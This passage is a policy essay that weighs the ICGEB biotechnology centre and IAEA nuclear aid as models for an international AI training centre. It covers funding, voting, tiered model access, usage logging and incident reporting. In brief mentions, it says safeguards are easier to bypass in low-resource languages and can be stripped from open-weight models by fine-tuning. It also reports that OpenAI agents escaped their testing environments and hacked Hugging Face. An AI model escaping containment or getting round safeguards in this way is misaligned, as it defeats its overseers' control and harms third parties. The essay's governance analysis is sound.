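The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to consider this problem for much longer. Its technical cooperation programme provides training, expert advice and equipment, mostly for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. Under the agency's statute, a government that receives help with a project must accept safeguards where they are relevant. It must also promise not to use the help for any military purpose, a promise that ICGEB's members do not make.

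The IAEA can also cut off help. In 2007 it froze or curtailed 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran, after Security Council resolution 1737 limited its cooperation with the country to purposes such as food, medicine and safety. The Council gave ICGEB no comparable instruction.

A promise of peaceful use offers limited protection without inspections. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes, but there were no inspections. India took plutonium from the reactor for the nuclear explosion it set off in 1974, which it described as peaceful. Inspections also have limits, because they need the host country's consent. By June 2026, IAEA inspectors could not enter Iran, according to *IAEA's inability to enter Iran prevents oversight of nuclear program* (Rowe, 2026).

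Political scientists have tested whether peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argued that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident it would work.

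In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own programme and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is more troubling than Fuhrmann's result for anyone who relies on an international body to make sharing safe, because the aid came with the agency's conditions.

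Even a large relative effect can mean few extra weapons programmes when such programmes are rare. If aid raised a country's yearly chance of starting one from one in a thousand to five in a thousand (again, invented figures), 995 of every thousand recipients would still not start one that year. With so few programmes to study, reclassifying one or two countries can also change the result.

Critics have raised two main objections. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes from sensitive help, such as uranium enrichment plants, and that ordinary civilian cooperation matters much less. The other objection is that a government may ask for civilian help because it already wants a bomb, in which case the aid did not cause the ambition. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover what leaders privately intended.

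Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepted that an energy programme makes a country more technically able to build weapons, but found the link to actual weapons overstated. Civilian programmes attract foreign attention, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons effort. They also leave a country dependent on foreign fuel and technology, so sanctions would hurt it more.

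Nobody seems to have done an equivalent study for biology. It would be very difficult because, although a researcher could count ICGEB's fellowships and grants by country, there is no reliable list of biological weapons programmes to compare them with. The nuclear findings still suggest which kinds of training to examine most closely. The nearest biological counterpart to help with the fuel cycle is probably long practical training with dangerous microbes, while a course on making filgrastim is closer to a hospital's use of radioactive isotopes. The boundary is less clear in biology because many basic methods are used in both kinds of work.

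### Does open membership reassure or spread risk?

Supporters of open membership can make an argument like Miller's. A scientist who spends three years in Trieste works beside people from many countries, publishes the results, and keeps colleagues abroad who may notice if the publications stop. Isolated scientists have fewer chances to speak to outsiders. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat during a trip to Paris. Exclusion also harms the many people who want only to make vaccines, and it would add to the grievances over Article X.

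The visibility is much weaker than in nuclear energy, however, because reactors are large, depend on imported fuel and are normally inspected, whereas ICGEB sees its fellows only while they are in its laboratories. Membership has not made governments reliably open. The BWC asks its parties for yearly reports on their biological facilities and research, and more than 110 submitted one in 2024. Iran had submitted only two since 2011, both incomplete, according to the State Department. China has reported every year since 1989, but the United States says it has never disclosed its past biological weapons programme. Iran and China might have reported even less if they had not been ICGEB members, but there is no evidence that membership changed what they did.

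Critics who see open membership as a proliferation risk are right that ICGEB passes on skills with almost no security check of its own, but their case for excluding whole countries is weaker. The three accused members all have substantial biotechnology industries and could replace what the centre gives them. The members that depend on it most are generally small and poor, and none of the American findings of 2025 concerns them.

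Reviewing the proposed work would address more of the worry than screening people by nationality. The United States has tried this with nuclear aid. Its national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed IAEA projects between 1998 and 2006 and found some potential proliferation risk in 43, or less than 3%, according to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The IAEA went ahead with most of the 43, so the review had little effect. But the small number flagged suggests that a centre could examine its sensitive projects closely without delaying the rest. A similar review at ICGEB would probably have approved a doctorate like Taha's, since the risk lay in what the student did years later.

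## What would a centre for AI copy from it, and what would it have to add?

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed ICGEB as a model for AI. People who design international AI bodies usually start from other institutions. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has asked whether AI governance could copy CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an expert commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for lessons in international security agreements. A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 35 familiar examples, 24 neglected ones and 49 proposals for new AI bodies. ICGEB's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of Biotech* discusses AI as a tool for biologists, for example in drug discovery and remote diagnosis.

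ICGEB deserves more attention as a model for an AI centre. CERN's founding countries already had strong physicists, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs no laboratories. The IAEA teaches a dual-use subject to poorer countries, but it has inspectors. ICGEB has taught them biotechnology for four decades without inspectors, and a centre for AI would probably also start without them.

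### From laboratory benches to computing power

For an AI centre, the equivalent of a shared laboratory would be a shared pool of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. A researcher could use such a pool without leaving home, which would cost much less than three years in Trieste and reduce the risk that the best students emigrate.

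But remote users would miss what fellows learn from the people around them. Temitope Salaam could have stayed in Lagos and read about plastic-making bacteria, but she went to Lahore to work with someone who already grew them. AI researchers also learn a lot informally, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. An AI centre would do well to copy the fellowships, even though people could use its machines remotely.

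At ICGEB, a student in a plant group would need a different supervisor and different equipment to work on dangerous viruses. But a fellow given access to a general-purpose AI model to study crop disease can use it the same afternoon to look for flaws in a bank's software. An AI centre would therefore lack what is probably ICGEB's most effective limit on misuse, and would have to design a replacement.

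Host-country finance would be harder to copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, several times ICGEB's yearly income, and the strongest models since then have cost far more. A centre of ICGEB's size could rent such models or adapt free ones, but it could not build them. Italy's buildings in Trieste have lasted for decades, whereas GPUs fall behind within a few years, so a host would have to promise to replace them regularly. It would also have to promise a great deal of electricity.

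An AI centre should prefer cash to gifts in kind, as the Selected Committee did, though such gifts are as tempting now as they were in 1983. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests that companies offer poorer countries cheap or at-cost services, and gain new customers and recruits in return. Credits for one company's models would help a centre open quickly, but its fellows would train on that company's products, and the company could withdraw the credits.

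### Seventy votes and a few companies

ICGEB can give each member one vote because no member, and no company, controls the techniques it teaches. But companies own most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time. Three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through paid online connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article is by an employee of Reflection, which builds open AI models and so has an interest in the argument. Still, if all 70 governors of an AI centre voted to give its fellows a particular model, the owner could refuse.

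ICGEB was founded without the United States and Japan, which hurt its funding more than its expertise. An AI centre without the United States might lack the best models. But American membership on terms like ICGEB's looks unlikely. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

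ICGEB's supplementary budget offers a way round this. Britain pays for fellowships there without being a member, and an American company or agency could fund an AI centre's courses in the same way. Members would keep their equal votes on everything else, but outsiders would still decide whether to provide what the members most wanted.

### Teaching safety when the students can test the product

Safety training might work better in AI than it did in biotechnology. Caribbean officials learned to assess GMOs, then returned to offices that received hardly any applications. Officials trained to test AI systems would have plenty to do, because people in their countries already use such systems.

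Their work could also help the companies that build the models. Users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little written material than in English, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of work by its scientific panel on AI. A fellow who speaks such a language could find failures that a tester in California would miss, which is a kind of advantage few ICGEB trainees have had over their teachers.

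But students who learn to test safeguards also learn ways around them. An AI centre would need to teach about deliberate misuse as a separate subject with its own teaching time, since ICGEB's courses on biological threats have sometimes given it only one session in six. It would also need working rules about who may practise on which model, because ICGEB's voluntary code seems to have had little effect.

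### Skills travel with people, but anyone can copy a model

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people can do the work without being able to write down everything they know, so ICGEB's unit in Trieste trains a company's staff as well as handing over a protocol. The skill spreads only as fast as one person can teach another. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files. Anyone who has them can make a thousand copies in a day, and each works as well as the original.

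Some companies publish those files, which contain a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, including people in countries that no centre has helped. In late 2026 the best of them are only months behind the leading closed models. A user with some expertise can also remove many of a model's safeguards by training it further.

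A centre that refuses a fellow access to a closed model therefore delays that fellow's access to similar abilities by perhaps half a year. The delay may be valuable because it gives software companies time to fix flaws before more people can find them. But it makes no sense to require a security declaration for a class on a model that is already free to download.

A centre would still be useful even though open models exist, because the largest ones need expensive machines and many people lack internet access. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in July that a third of humanity is still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The UN's scientific panel thinks countries can get useful results from narrower systems, or by adapting open models with rented computing power and local data. It found that investment is scarcest in data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier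 models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A centre could do most good by training people to collect that data and adapt the models, which is close to what ICGEB already does in biology.

AI also adds a hazard with no good parallel in a fermenter, because AI agents carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A fellow at an AI centre could therefore set a task in good faith and still cause a serious incident.

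### Two United Nations efforts

The UN is pursuing two projects that resemble parts of ICGEB. One is a Global Fund for AI, which Guterres set out in July 2025. With $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions, it would give the least equipped countries a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models over two to four years. The need is real, since 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. The sum sounds enormous beside ICGEB's budget, but the UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable. If the fund raised the full $3 billion and spread it evenly among them over four years, each would receive:

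$3,000 million ÷ 92 ÷ 4 ≈ $8 million a year

That could pay for a national training centre and a modest set of GPUs, though not for a frontier model.

The money has not appeared. Guterres called for $3 billion again in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), and on 23 November the UN still described the fund as his proposal (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December.

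The fund's design improves on ICGEB's in one respect, by including independent evaluations and a yearly public report on whether countries' AI abilities have changed. ICGEB's record most lacks this kind of evidence. The evaluators would need to be strict. The UN's proposal praises a German course for officials because over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A whole government produces a national strategy, so it is unclear what that figure counts.

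Like the 1983 statutes, the 2025 proposal does not require recipients to promise peaceful use, though it ties payments to milestones and calls for "shared normative commitments". Donors would sit on the steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, so the countries most worried about misuse could add conditions later. Recipients might then see those conditions as the donors' rather than their own.

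The other project, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres and organisations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). Institutions from 12 countries, including China, India, Germany, Kenya and Brazil, signed its framework at the launch, as did the African Union. No American institution signed. The members plan joint courses, wider use of open computing and data, and academic exchange, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026). Neither account of the launch mentions rules on misuse.

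This is close to the "light body" that France wanted in 1982, with national institutes linked like ICGEB's Affiliated Centres but no central laboratory. It was quick to set up, and it needs no host to pay for a building. It also has the weakness UNIDO's experts identified in 1981. Guinea may gain a good deal from a link to institutes in Germany and China, but a country with no AI centre has nothing to connect to the network.

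### Seventy states and 210 fellows

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for a "controllable and secure" way to share algorithms, computing power and data between countries. A worked example shows what control might involve. Suppose that 70 states join a centre and each sends three fellows a year, or 210 in all. Each fellow gets a year's training and an account with one of the strongest commercial models. If an account costs $500 a month, an invented but plausible figure, the yearly bill is:

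210 × $500 × 12 = $1.26 million

A body with ICGEB's income could afford that. The table gives two sets of rules it might adopt.

| | Rules like ICGEB's | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Promise by governments | None | Peaceful use of whatever the centre provides |
| Record of use | None | The centre keeps a log for a year |
| Access | The same for every fellow | Three tiers, according to the project |
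| After an incident | No duty to report | The centre informs every member |

Under the first set, all 70 states join and none feels singled out. Nearly all the fellows do the work they came to do. One adapts a model to answer farmers' questions in Wolof, and another uses one to read chest X-rays. Then somebody uses an account to attack a hospital's network. The centre learns of the attack from the hospital and cannot tell which fellow was responsible or whether an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

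Two of ICGEB's legal provisions would make an AI centre less safe. The first, a duty to publish results, might require the centre to release a model it had trained to find software flaws. Someone who reads a paper on bird flu still needs a laboratory and skill to use its methods, but a published model can do much of the work itself. The second, the inviolability of the premises, would keep the police from the centre's servers until the Director consented.

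A centre that set no conditions of its own would still inherit its supplier's, on which its members would have no vote. Companies keep records of how customers use their models and close accounts that break their terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered their services in China, Russia or Iran, so a fellow working remotely from Tehran would have no account, whatever the governors decided.

**The peaceful-use promise** would probably deter few members. All but four of ICGEB's 69 members have already accepted a comparable duty by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. At the same rate, about 66 of the 70 would sign. The promise would do little harm to trust, since every government would make the same one, and it would give the governors grounds to suspend a member. Like the promises in early nuclear cooperation, it would be weak without checks. It would be harder to write than its biological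 counterpart because no treaty bans military AI as a class and many armed forces use AI lawfully. A short list of forbidden uses, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, would be clearer than the word "peaceful". Adding surveillance of political opponents to the list would be easy to defend but would probably deter more members than everything else on it.

**Logged use** would cost more trust. Fellows might avoid sensitive but legitimate questions, and governments might fear that a rival was reading their research. The reading itself would be manageable. If each fellow gives the model 20 tasks a day for 220 days, the year's total is 924,000. Suppose that software flags one task in 500 for a person to check:

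924,000 ÷ 500 ÷ 220 ≈ 8 a working day

Two or three reviewers from different countries could handle that, and most of what they read would be innocent. For patient records and other confidential material, the centre could run an open-weight model on its own machines so that no company would see the data. Perhaps half a dozen governments would still refuse, though ICGEB's record gives no firm basis for that estimate.

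**Tiered access** could take little work to run or far too much, depending on what decides the tier. In a sensible version, anyone could use open-weight models, including people from non-member states, and every fellow could use a commercial model with its normal safeguards. Only projects that need weaker safeguards, such as research on defending power grids from hackers, would go to a committee. When American laboratories reviewed proposed IAEA projects, they flagged just under 3%. At that rate, the committee would review about six cases a year from 210 fellows.

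If nationality decided the tier instead, the centre might lose most of the states it was meant for. In September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Governments that felt shut out could turn to other bodies, such as the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*). The committee should give reasons for each refusal and hear appeals, because diplomats' main complaint about export controls on biological equipment was secrecy.

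**Incident reports** should come from the centre, not from governments. Just over 110 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 parties submitted their yearly report in 2024. At that rate, only about 41 of an AI centre's 70 members would comply, and the others might have the most to report. The centre could report on its own accounts without anyone's cooperation. Its reports might sometimes be embarrassing, but Guterres has argued that openness about incidents and near misses helps countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua.

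The centre could win back some trust by putting conditions on its suppliers too. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the November summit that a government buying AI must be able to shut it off, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. Suppliers could also promise to tell members about incidents involving their models and to give notice before withdrawing them. Small states would then get protection as well as checks. By these rough estimates, the centre would keep about 60 of its 70 members, and it would know which account was used to attack the hospital.

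Most of these conditions belong in the access agreement that each fellow and institute signs, rather than in a treaty that might be as slow to amend as ICGEB's Statutes. *Governing dual-use technologies* stresses that AI agreements will have to adapt to technical breakthroughs. A board could revise an access agreement every year and move a model to the unrestricted tier once an equally capable one was free to download.

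### Is biology a poor analogy?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the comparison misleading. Biotechnology is one industry, while AI is spreading into nearly all of them and into armies and police forces. Biologists need living material, equipment and months of practice, which slow down anyone who means harm. AI improves so fast that a course could be out of date before a second group of fellows arrived. Companies own the technology and some of it circulates for free, so a centre for AI would control much less of what it taught than ICGEB did. On this view, ICGEB's uneventful record is no guide to AI, because it may result more from the difficulty of biology than from anything the centre did.

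The sceptic is right about that last point. Nobody should expect an AI centre to have as few known incidents as ICGEB, which is why the worked example includes the attack on the hospital. But the most useful features to copy come from decisions that have little to do with cells or DNA: who would pay, who would vote, whom to admit, what members would promise and whether anyone would check the results. ICGEB's founders had to make these decisions, and an AI centre faces them too. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that an international AI body may need an inspiring purpose, beyond policing, to attract good technical staff. ICGEB is evidence that a laboratory with such a purpose can recruit scientists for decades on a modest budget.

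The differences mostly strengthen the case for deciding early how to handle misuse. ICGEB could leave misuse out of its treaty and take it up twenty years later, partly because knowledge of genetic engineering spread slowly, from person to person. An AI centre that waited even two years to start keeping a log would already have trained 420 fellows and would have no record of what they had done with its models.
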